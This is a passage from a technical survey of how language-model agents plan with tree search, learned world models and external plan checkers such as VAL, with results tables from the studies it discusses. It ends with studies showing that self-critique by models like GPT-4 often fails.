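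*Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) studied how two search methods use a limited number of tokens on maths problems. The first was a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and the second saved tokens by merging branches with similar wording. The table shows how often each method, using Llama 3.1 8B, produced a complete answer, right or wrong, on a set of 500 harder problems.

| Token limit | Monte Carlo tree search | Merging similar branches |
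|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 26.0% | 67.4% |
| 5,000 | 46.6% | 76.2% |
| 8,000 | 62.2% | 81.8% |
| 10,000 | 68.8% | 82.0% |

Monte Carlo tree search starts slowly because its value estimates are unreliable until it has followed enough paths to the end. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, it gave no answer to about three quarters of the problems. Merging reaches an answer sooner but soon stops benefiting from a higher token limit. It used about 2,000 tokens on average whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000, because it had permanently discarded the other branches. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, merging ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 easier problems.

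Explicit states could make it safer to merge search branches. If two sequences of moves in Blocksworld lead to the same list of facts, the search can keep the shorter one and drop the other without losing any solution. Similar wording is a much weaker reason to merge, since two descriptions of a kitchen can differ by one word and have the cup in different cupboards.

### Search and reasoning models

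The models in RAP's experiments wrote a plan from beginning to end and could not easily reconsider an early step. Reasoning models can backtrack within their own answers, which is part of what RAP's code did for the earlier models, and the strongest now solve much larger Blocksworld problems with no external search. RAP's large gains on LLaMA-33B and Llama 2 70B are therefore poor evidence of how much it would help reasoning models.

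More recent results don't settle the question either. Mahila and colleagues used small Llama models, and Li used Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-32B. Li ran RAP only on Llama 3 8B, because RAP needs a model that continues a text directly and doesn't work with the chat format of the other models. Using RAP with a chat-based reasoning model would require changing its prompts and perhaps its rewards.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, that tree search is most effective when final answers can be checked reliably. The main examples are mathematics with numerical answers and code with automatic tests. In these areas, they report that methods based on Monte Carlo tree search routinely gain 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer, always picking the most probable next token. Greedy decoding is easier to beat than a reasoning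 model given the same amount of computation. The survey also calls for a common way of reporting computation, to show whether gains come from better search or from more tokens.

Search is still useful in training. A program can run a slow search on many problems, keep the successful solutions and train a model on them. The model may then produce similar solutions without searching each time. Systems for mathematics and code already do this. This also requires an accurate way to check the search results, since otherwise the model would learn from bad solutions.

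Search may also be worthwhile for models that are cheap to run. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that methods such as Monte Carlo tree search and Tree of Thoughts brought smaller models closer to the leading models of the time on planning problems stated in ordinary language. Search requires extra model calls, which offset some of the savings, so the benefit depends on how much less the smaller model costs.

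An external search stores each predicted state as a separate record. A program can check that record against known rules, or replace it with a real observation after the agent acts. The search can also run the same plan from many guesses about a hidden fact, as LLM-MCTS does with the contents of a house. A reasoning model could attempt all this in its own text, but it would have to avoid mixing up facts from different alternatives. External search therefore seems most likely to help a reasoning model when important facts are hidden and a program can check the outcome. Many software agents use a much smaller search that predicts only the result of each candidate for the next action.

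## Do predicted consequences help an agent choose actions?

An agent that shops online or edits files usually chooses one action at a time. With a world model, it can compare the predicted results of several actions before it takes one. This matters most when an action can't be undone, such as submitting an order. This comparison also takes far less computation than tree search, because most systems look only one action ahead.

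The usual loop has four steps:

1. A language model, acting as the policy, proposes a few candidate actions.
2. A world model predicts the result of each candidate.
3. An evaluator, often the same language model as the policy, rates how much each predicted result helps with the task.
4. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest rating, observes the real result and starts again.

An agent can choose a bad action even if every prediction is right, because the policy may not propose a good action or the evaluator may misjudge the predicted results.

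### Two web agents

Gu, Zhang and colleagues applied the loop to websites with a system called WebDreamer in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024). In their example, an agent on a shopping site can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. OpenAI's GPT-4o briefly describes how each action would change the page. It then scores each simulated result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages the scores over several simulations. "Electronics" gets the highest average, 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

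WebDreamer was compared with a reactive agent, which chooses actions using only the current page, and with a tree search that explores the real site. The table shows success rates on three sets of tasks.

| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as world model | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
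| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Tree search on the real site | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |

Tree search did best on VisualWebArena, but it has to reset the site whenever it backtracks, which is possible only on a private copy of the site. It was also slow, averaging 786 seconds on a shopping task, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for the reactive agent. Some of WebDreamer's gains are small in absolute terms. For example, it solved about five more tasks than the reactive agent on Mind2Web-Live.

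Dreamer-7B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open-weight model that reads images as well as text. To create its training data, a program clicked and typed on random web pages, and a larger model described what changed after each action. After training on 3.1 million of these examples, the small model was nearly as useful as GPT-4o as a world model.

To find out whether the predictions mattered, Gu and colleagues removed them and had the evaluator rate the candidate actions directly. This version did only slightly better than the reactive agent, so most of the gain came from the simulated results. Looking two or three actions ahead still beat the reactive agent, but by less than looking one action ahead. In the longer simulations, GPT-4o tended to generate helpful next actions that were not available on the predicted page. Every candidate then seemed to lead towards the goal,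 so the ratings no longer separated good candidates from bad.

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) begins with two tests. Language models did little better than guessing when they had to predict the result of an action on a web page, but they chose actions better when they were shown the results. In the first test, four models saw a web page and an action and had to pick which of two similar pages came next. They were right 54.75% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. In the second, the models had to pick the right action out of ten. GPT-4o was right 53% of the time from the current page alone and 73% of the time when it also saw the real result of each action.

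Chae and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B as a world model on about 14,000 transitions. Most of a web page stays the same after a click, so they trained the model to predict only the differences. A program compared the pages before and after each action and listed what had appeared, disappeared or changed. A language model then turned the list into a short description. They trained a second Llama model to rate progress towards the goal.

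On the 812 tasks of WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the loop raised GPT-4o's success rate from 13.1% to 16.6%, even though the agent could take only 5 actions per task with the loop and 30 without it. A smaller test with GPT-4o mini as the agent compared several kinds of prediction on 200 tasks.

| What the evaluator received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 18.0% |
| Prediction from a prompted GPT-4o mini | 17.5% |
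| Full page from a trained model | 14.5% |
| Description of changes from a trained model | 22.0% |

The best version solved only eight more tasks than the version without predictions, so this is modest evidence. Still, prompting GPT-4o mini did not help here, whereas prompting GPT-4o did help in WebDreamer. GPT-4o mini is weaker and received a text version of each page instead of a screenshot, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

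In a sample of 50 faulty predictions from the trained model, 42% described things that could not have been there, such as products the shop doesn't sell. Another 26% were wrong about how a page works, such as a prediction that a search would succeed when the agent had not deleted the old text from the search box. Another 24% were true but too vague to be useful, such as a prediction that the user would see various order-related functions.

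### Why a strong agent can lose

Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your World Model*, made a much broader comparison, testing four open-weight agents in five text environments. Three of the environments, ALFWorld, TextWorld and WebShop, appear in earlier sections. The others are Sotopia, in which the agent negotiates with another language model, and Chameleon, a word game in which players try to spot the one who doesn't know the secret word.

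At each step, the agent listed five actions in order of preference. The world model predicted what would follow each one, and the agent's own language model rated the results from 1 to 10. The world model was one of the following:

- a prompted model, with or without a few random examples;
- a fine-tuned model, trained on recorded transitions;
- a retrieval-based model, whose prompt included the five most similar recorded transitions;
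- a hybrid, trained to make predictions with retrieved transitions in its prompt;
- the real environment, which served as a perfect world model.

Each score is the agent's result divided by what the same agent achieved with the perfect model. A score of 0.90 therefore means 90% of that result, not success on 90% of tasks. The table shows scores for one weak agent, Mistral-7B, and the strongest, Gemma-4-31B. "Prompted" means prompted without examples.

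| Agent and environment | No world model | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Retrieval | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ALFWorld | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B, WebShop | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-31B, TextWorld | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
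| Gemma-4-31B, Sotopia | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The prompted model raised the scores of the three weaker agents in 13 of 15 cases, though sometimes only slightly. It lowered Gemma-4-31B's score in four of the five environments. That score fell most in Chameleon, from 0.78 to about zero, where the world model has to predict what other players will say.

The same predictions can help one agent and harm another. Suppose, for example, that after seeing predictions, an agent abandons a right first choice 25% of the time and corrects a wrong one 50% of the time. If its first choice is right 90% of the time, its accuracy drops to 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 50% = 72.5%. If its first choice is right 30% of the time, its accuracy rises to 57.5%. With these numbers, predictions help only agents whose first choice is right less than two thirds of the time.

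Better predictions change that balance. The fine-tuned model improved Gemma-4-31B's score in every environment except Chameleon. The hybrid improved it in every environment and gave the best result in 17 of the 20 combinations of agent and environment. Across all 20, the hybrid averaged 77% of what the perfect model achieved, compared with 60% for the next best method. However, the hybrid has to learn from runs in the environment, so these results offer little help to a planner in an environment where nobody has collected runs.

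### Agents with an exact simulator

In Ashok and colleagues' experiment, a program ran the loop, so the agent could not choose whether to simulate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose at each step whether to take an action directly or try it in a simulator first. They tested nine models that can read images on four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a place in a simulated home, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban.

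The simulator was a copy of the environment in its current state, so its predictions were correct. The table shows results for five of the nine agents. "Used the simulator" is the share of cases in which the agent tried at least one action in the simulator.

| Agent | Used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
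| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Five of the nine agents used the simulator in fewer than 30% of cases. With access to it, average success fell for six agents, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Llama 4 Maverick, which used the simulator almost every time, had the largest drop. Results on single tasks sometimes differed from these averages. For example, GPT-5's success on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%. When Qian and colleagues required every agent to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four tasks.

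Because the predictions contained no errors, these results must come from how the agents used them or from the set-up. Qian and colleagues examined individual cases with GPT-4o's help and found agents that repeated the same actions, kept replanning without making progress or misread the simulator's output. Agents also tended to simulate a single idea to confirm it instead of comparing alternatives. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, but agents may have made more calls on harder tasks.

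The step limit may also have contributed. As Qian and colleagues describe the procedure, simulated actions count towards the same limit as real ones. An agent that simulates every move could therefore run out of steps, which would disadvantage forced simulation in particular.

A perfect world model helped every agent that Ashok and colleagues tested, since none of them scored above 0.96 without one. The two experiments used different agents and tasks, so their results are only loosely comparable. But a likely reason for the difference is that Ashok and colleagues' program always simulated five candidates and carried out the highest-rated one, whereas Qian and colleagues' agents had to organise the comparison of candidates themselves.

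A small experiment by Chae and colleagues suggests the same thing. On WebArena's map tasks, GPT-4o mini succeeded 11.6% of the time without a world model, 13.4% when it could revise its chosen action after seeing the predicted result, and 22.3% when the program compared several candidate actions.

Qian and colleagues did not test Claude or Gemini models, and the agents they tested are no longer current. Newer agents have had much more training in tool use and may handle a simulator better.

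### Learning from mistakes and withholding doubtful predictions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, tried to make predictions more accurate and to keep bad ones from reaching the agent. In their system, WorldEvolver, the agent drafts one action, reads a prediction of its result, then makes a final choice. Neither the agent nor the world model is trained further. Only the text in the world model's prompt changes, and this text comes from two memories that start empty.

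The first memory stores real transitions. When the agent drafts an action, the program retrieves the five stored transitions whose actions share the most words with the draft. The second memory stores rules. When a prediction is wrong, a language model compares it with the real result and writes a rule meant to prevent the same mistake. Each rule has a score that rises when later results support it and falls when they contradict it. The program leaves out any rule whose score is no longer positive.

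The prediction then goes through a filter, which computes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the world model gave to the tokens it wrote. For a prediction of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, this is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If the result is below a threshold, the agent chooses an action without seeing the prediction. The result depends on how probable the exact wording was, so the filter can also discard a correct prediction that the model could have phrased in many ways.

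With Gemma-4-26B, the memories raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the real result from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld (SciWorld in earlier sections), an environment of simple science experiments. Some of this gain probably comes from wording, as in the earlier tests of prompted models, because the retrieved transitions also show how the environment phrases its responses.

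The effect on the agent's success was much smaller. The table compares agents that had no world model with agents that used the full version of WorldEvolver. ReAct and ReflAct are two ways of prompting the agent to reason before it acts. A task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

| Model and environment | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld (134 tasks) | 23.9% → 26.1% | 26.1% → 27.6% |
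| Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld (90 tasks) | 44.4% → 52.2% | 42.2% → 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, ALFWorld | 49.3% → 50.7% | 50.0% → 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, ScienceWorld | 65.6% → 63.3% | 60.0% → 63.3% |

Gemma-4-26B improved in all four settings, by at most seven tasks. GPT-5.4 mini, the stronger agent, improved in two and got worse in two, and the differences are within the margin of error. The filter seems to have helped, since success was higher with it in all eight settings. Other methods often lowered success. The prompted version of Imagine-then-Plan, Liu and colleagues' method from an earlier section, reduced GPT-5.4 mini's success in ALFWorld under ReAct from 49.3% to 38.8%.

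Zhang and colleagues also measured how much WorldEvolver depends on what it has learned from earlier tasks. When they emptied both memories before each recorded run, exact-match accuracy in ScienceWorld fell from 52% to 21%. In the corresponding planning test, they emptied the memories before each task, and success fell by only 1.1 percentage points, about one task in 90.

The two tests differ slightly. In the planning test, the memories carried over across all five attempts at a task. Later attempts could draw on earlier ones, so the predictions were probably more than 21% accurate. The planning test also left out the confidence filter, so the filter can't have protected the agent from the worse predictions.

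### Why accuracy and usefulness separate

A prediction affects the outcome of a task only if it changes what the agent does. For a single decision,

gain from predicting = P(the choice changes) × average improvement when it changes.

Accuracy affects the result of this formula only through the two factors, and its effect on them can be weak for several reasons.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 mini may have gained so little from predicted consequences because it could already predict what would happen. A capable model can work out that opening a fridge shows what is inside, so giving it an accurate prediction of this doesn't change its choice.

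An error may also leave the ranking of the candidate actions unchanged. In Yang and colleagues' example, a model greatly overrated the better of two actions and so still chose it. Even when an error leads to a worse action, the agent can often recover. An agent that looks for the mug in the wrong cupboard wastes a step or two, but then sees that the mug isn't there.

Even accurate predictions don't help an agent choose if they are the same for every action. For example, a world model might correctly predict that each of two links "opens a new page", which gives the agent no reason to prefer either one. The vague predictions that Chae and colleagues found have this fault.

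Averages also don't show which steps matter. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small agent sampled four actions at each step in ALFWorld. A critic, a network trained to estimate the probability of eventual success from a given state, then rated the state after each action. The table shows the agent's success rate with different ways of choosing among the four actions.

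| How the agent chose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The most common of the four actions | 56.9% |
| Results predicted by an untrained model | 61.7% |
| Results predicted by a trained model | 66.4% |
| True results | 70.4% |
| True results without newly revealed objects | 59.1% |

The trained model's predictions were exactly right 99.7% of the time when the result followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when the action revealed new objects. The last two rows suggest that newly revealed objects account for most of the benefit of knowing the true results, so the model was least accurate on the predictions that would help the agent most.

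Even so, choosing actions by the model's predictions worked better than choosing by the true results with the new objects left out. A guess about what is inside a fridge can get details wrong, and so fail an exact-match test, but still lead the agent to the right part of the kitchen.

In Ashok and colleagues' tests, a world model that was much more accurate than another was usually more useful to the agent, but one that was only slightly more accurate could be less useful. They had a language model rate the accuracy of each world model's predictions from 1 to 10. For Mistral-7B in TextWorld, the retrieval-based model was more accurate than the prompted one (4.2 compared with 3.5), but the agent scored lower with it (0.55 compared with 0.63). The hybrid model had the highest accuracy of the three (4.6), and the agent scored highest with it (0.76).

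### Checking a single irreversible action

If most predictions don't change the outcome, an agent can simulate only the actions it can't undo. In WebShop, buying a product ends the task, even if the product is wrong. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase in a world model first. Agents bought the product if the simulated purchase succeeded and kept shopping if it didn't. The table shows success rates for four of the seven agents, by the maximum number of these checks per task.

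| Agent | No checks | 2 checks | 4 checks | 10 checks | 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Checking helped all seven agents at every limit, although often by only one to four points. This setting favours the method because a bad purchase can't be undone, whereas the agent loses only a little time if the world model wrongly rejects a good one.

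A higher limit did not always help. GPT-4o kept improving up to 50 checks, but GPT-5 lost nearly all of its gain. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks fill the history with simulated failures, which changes the agent's behavior and leads it into situations that the world model predicts less well. Extra checks may also hurt because each one is another chance for the world model to approve a bad purchase.

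### Using predictions to train the agent

All these methods need a world model while the agent is working, but Gao and colleagues' method uses one only during training. It builds on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method. An agent in ALFWorld or ScienceWorld receives a reward only at the end, so a failed run doesn't show which step was the mistake. PPO's critic estimates how each action changed the chance of success, but only for actions that the agent took.

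The WM-PPO method extends the estimate to actions that the agent considered but did not take. At each step, the agent samples four responses and carries out the first. The world model predicts the state each response would lead to, and the critic rates these states. If one response's predicted state is rated highest, that response receives a credit of +3/4 and the other three receive −1/4 each. Training then makes that response more probable and the others less probable. The average of the four ratings serves as an extra training target for the critic.

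In one ScienceWorld task, these ratings separated a bad choice from a good one. The agent has to select a non-living thing and then move it into a box. The game lets it select the air, but air can't go into a box. The critics rated this choice's chance of success at 3% to 34%, compared with 54% to 80% for walking into the hallway. When Gao and colleagues continued the game from each choice, the agent failed all 24 times after selecting the air and succeeded 19 out of 24 times after going to the hallway.

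The critic is often wrong when two ratings are close, so the method keeps testing it against real outcomes. It replays a run up to a random step, tries a different action and continues to the end. The critic's preferences at a given gap in ratings get more weight in training if they have recently led to better outcomes, and little or none if they haven't.

The extra runs also teach the agent something, so the table includes a version of PPO that has them but makes no predictions.

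| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with the extra runs | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| WM-PPO without the extra target for the critic | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

PPO and WM-PPO took a similar number of real actions in training. The extra runs account for more than half of WM-PPO's advantage over PPO in ALFWorld, while nearly all of the advantage in ScienceWorld comes from the predictions. WM-PPO needed about three to four times as much computing time as PPO, so it makes most sense where real interaction is slow or expensive.

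Gao and colleagues also tested Lu and colleagues' method, which trains the agent to predict observations without rating them. It reached 85.4% in ALFWorld but only 35.6% in ScienceWorld, less than ordinary PPO. The result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that in ScienceWorld, the harder environment, learning what an action does helps less than learning whether its effect makes success more likely.

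### Rosen's criterion

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen similarly distinguished predicting from using a prediction. In a 1985 book, he defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its environment and changes its present state according to what the model predicts for a later time.

The loop of proposing, predicting, rating and acting meets the definition. WebDreamer clicks "Electronics" because of the page it predicts will follow, and a different prediction could have led to a different click. An agent that simulates only its purchases meets the definition only when it is deciding whether to buy. Qian and colleagues' agents could consult an exact model, but in the runs where they never did, the model had no influence on their actions.

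A language model that only answers questions about hypothetical actions does not meet the definition of an anticipatory system, though it could become part of one. It may correctly predict that a command would delete a file, but the prediction has no effect until a program or a person acts on it. A reasoning model is a less clear case, because it can write down what a move would lead to and then choose a different move. The written prediction may or may not have caused the change in any given case. A researcher could test this by altering the prediction and seeing whether the choice changes.

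The agent that WM-PPO produces is also hard to classify. Predictions shaped its policy during training, but it doesn't use the world model when it acts. It is anticipatory in Rosen's sense only if it has learned to make predictions of its own, and its success rate doesn't show whether it has.

Rosen's definition does not require the predictions to be right. In WebShop, Gemma-4-31B met the definition when it used a prompted world model to help choose actions, but it scored a third lower than without one.

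## What does an outside checker add?

An agent that relies on a language model's predictions also acts on the mistakes in them. One way to avoid this is to have the language model propose a whole plan and have other software work out where the plan leads. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, call this arrangement LLM-Modulo. They argue that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves, but are good at guessing plans that might work. The arrangement would suit any program that can make such guesses, so its value doesn't depend on whether they are right about language models.

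### The parts of the loop

The language model writes a candidate plan, and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics check whether the plan is correct. For a PDDL problem, the hard critic can be VAL, the standard verifier, but a simulator or a few lines of code that add up the cost of a trip can also serve as one. Soft critics judge style, such as whether a plan suits the user's preferences or whether people watching a robot would understand its behaviour. A language model may serve as a soft critic, because its mistakes there cannot let an invalid plan through. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan.

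Critics often need the plan in a particular format. VAL reads PDDL actions, for example, whereas a critic that checks deadlines may need a timeline. Language models convert well between formats, so Kambhampati and colleagues also use them to reformat plans for the critics.

If a critic finds a problem with a plan, a controller uses that feedback to write the next prompt. The prompt can include just an instruction to try again, or it can also include one error or a list of all of them. Some critics can also suggest a repair. The controller can also change the prompt to steer the model towards a different kind of plan.

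People help at two points. An expert helps to produce the model that the hard critics use once per domain, possibly starting from a language model's draft. For each problem, the user then fills in whatever the request left out, such as a budget. Nobody corrects individual plans, because that would take too long and a person who keeps prompting until the plan is right may be supplying the answer without noticing. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unconscious cues.

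### Seven rejected plans

In one of the group's runs, GPT-4 had to rearrange a single tower of four blocks. From top to bottom, the blocks were yellow, red, orange and blue. The goal was to have red on yellow and yellow on blue.

GPT-4's first plan began by unstacking the red block from the orange one. VAL checked this action against the initial state and found that the red block was not clear, because the yellow block was on it. The next prompt to GPT-4 listed "the red block is clear" as an unmet precondition of step 1.

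The second plan took yellow off first, and its first six actions were legal. Step 7 failed because it tried to pick up red, which had orange on it by then. The third plan failed at the same step. The fourth put every block on the table and stacked red on yellow, then failed at step 9 when it tried to pick up yellow, which was still under red.

The fourth plan had the right ten actions in the wrong order. It put red onto yellow before moving yellow onto blue. VAL's message identified the precondition that failed, but GPT-4 had to work out which earlier choice had caused the failure. Its next two plans also tried to pick up yellow while another block was on top of it. Every action in the seventh plan was legal, but the plan built the wrong tower, and VAL listed the two unmet goal conditions.

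### What acceptance guarantees

VAL kept all seven plans from reaching the user. The loop is sound in that every plan it accepts is correct according to the hard critics' model, but that model may not fit the world or cover everything the user wants. In one scheduling test described below, the task is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic checks only that each meeting is feasible. It would accept a plan to meet two friends even if the user could have met five.

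The loop isn't complete, because the language model may never write a valid plan. Suppose each attempt is valid with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of at least one valid plan in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of producing a valid plan, 15 attempts have a 79% chance of producing at least one. If the chance per attempt is 0.5%, that falls to 7%. Feedback can improve these odds if the model uses it well. If every attempt fails, the user still doesn't know whether a valid plan exists, whereas a classical planner can prove that none exists by searching every reachable state.

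### Results with VAL and with travel critics

Kambhampati and colleagues report results for GPT-4 with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL. The experiment used 150 problems that GPT-4 had failed at the first attempt, 50 from each of three domains.

| Domain | Solved | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 82% | 3.7 |
| Logistics (moving packages by truck and aeroplane) | 70% | 3.3 |
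| Blocksworld with misleading names | 10% | 7.0 |

In the last version, "attack" replaces "pick up" and "feast" replaces "unstack", but the puzzle is otherwise the same. VAL can check these plans as easily as the others. Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the low score to GPT-4's difficulty in producing plausible candidate plans. In one run, GPT-4 wrongly answered that the goal was impossible and repeated that answer until the rounds ran out.

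Their other case study is travel planning, where they report about six times the baseline success rate. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account and reports a somewhat smaller gain. The test has 180 requests, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400, and the prompt includes all the flights, hotels and restaurants needed. With up to ten rounds, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% (8 requests) to 20.6% (37 requests), or 4.6 times the baseline. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 0% to 5%.

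The scores are low partly because a plan must satisfy every constraint at once. Without the loop, GPT-4 Turbo's plans met 84.9% of the individual common-sense constraints, such as not repeating a restaurant, but only 25.6% of the plans met all of them. The loop raised these figures to 89.2% and 40.6%.

The success rate also depends on which critics take part. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell from 5% to 2.8% with only the common-sense critics, and to 1.1% with only a critic that checked the plan's format, so nearly all the plans that passed the format check were still bad.

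The critics in this study came from the benchmark's own scoring rules. In effect, the model could revise its answer several times using the scorer's corrections, whereas the baseline had one attempt. The gain is good evidence that a checker helps when one exists, but it doesn't show how well the method would work for a traveller whose wishes nobody has turned into code.

### Later versions of the loop

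In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) repeated the travel test with newer models and added three scheduling tasks. The table shows success rates before and after adding the loop, which again ran for up to ten rounds.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Travel requests | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Routes through several cities | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
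| Meetings with friends | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar appointments | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

The loop helped less on the hardest problems. On routes through ten cities, GPT-4o went from solving none of 200 to solving 6, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 8 to 15.

Some changes to the loop helped a great deal. In the travel test, a hotel with a seven-night minimum can never suit a five-night stay, so the controller can delete it from the next prompt. Deleting such options raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21.1% to 36.1%. On calendar appointments, asking GPT-4o mini for several candidates per round raised its score from 61.6% to 87.4%. The loop could then check many more candidates, which probably explains much of the gain.

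In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put the reasoning model o1-preview into the same kind of loop. The costs in the table are totals for the whole set of problems.

| Problems | Alone | With checker | Cost alone | Cost with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, at least 20 actions (110) | 23.6% | 98.2% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban (55) | 12.7% | 43.6% | $43 | $203 |
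| Travel requests (180) | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Routes through ten cities (200) | 4% | 15.5% | $131 | $535 |

Seven rounds were enough for nearly all the long Blocksworld problems. The route-planning test ended after four rounds because of its cost, so more rounds might have raised that score. A cheaper model used in a loop can also beat a reasoning model used without a loop. On calendar appointments, o1-mini scored 94% for $2.70, while GPT-4o mini with up to 50 rounds scored 97% for $2.48.

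Accepted plans can also serve as training data. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) trains a specialist model on plans that VAL has accepted, then tests it on new problems. Feedback during a run only occasionally fixed a plan that was nearly right.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

A simpler design would have the language model criticise its own plans, which seems reasonable because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested this idea on graph colouring, the problem of colouring a network of points so that no two connected points share a colour. Checking a colouring only requires looking at each connection.

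The experiment used 100 networks of 10 to 17 points, with 24 connections on average. GPT-4 proposed a colouring, and either GPT-4 itself or a correct program criticised it, for up to 15 rounds. The program's feedback was either just "not correct", the first error, or a full list of errors.

GPT-4 solved 16% of the problems with a single attempt and 1% when it criticised its own answers. It solved nearly 40% when the program criticised its answers instead, and the amount of detail in the feedback made no significant difference. GPT-4 also reached 40% when it made fifteen separate guesses per problem with no feedback and the program picked out any correct one.

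GPT-4 did worse with self-criticism than without it because it rejected correct answers. It produced a correct colouring in 40 of the 100 runs but never accepted one as correct. In 39 of those runs, it reported errors that did not exist and replaced the colouring with a worse answer. The remaining run counted as solved only because it reached the round limit just after GPT-4 produced the correct colouring.

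*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the test to three more tasks. One is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each score is the percentage of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved.

| Task | One attempt | Self-criticism | Program: right or wrong | Program: first error | 15 attempts, no feedback |
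|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a good one. The results on three of the tasks fit this conclusion. In Blocksworld, however, telling the model its first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 68% for repeated attempts without feedback. Specific criticism seems to help when the model is competent enough in the domain to use it.

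Blocksworld is the only task in which self-criticism helped. In a separate test as a verifier, GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15% of valid Blocksworld plans and accepted 19% of invalid ones. When the problems used misleading names, it rejected 97% of the valid plans.

### Self-checking in newer models

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had much more success with self-criticism. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Self-criticism alone raised the model's success rate from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with VAL as critic. When the problems used misleading names, self-criticism raised the rate from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as with VAL.

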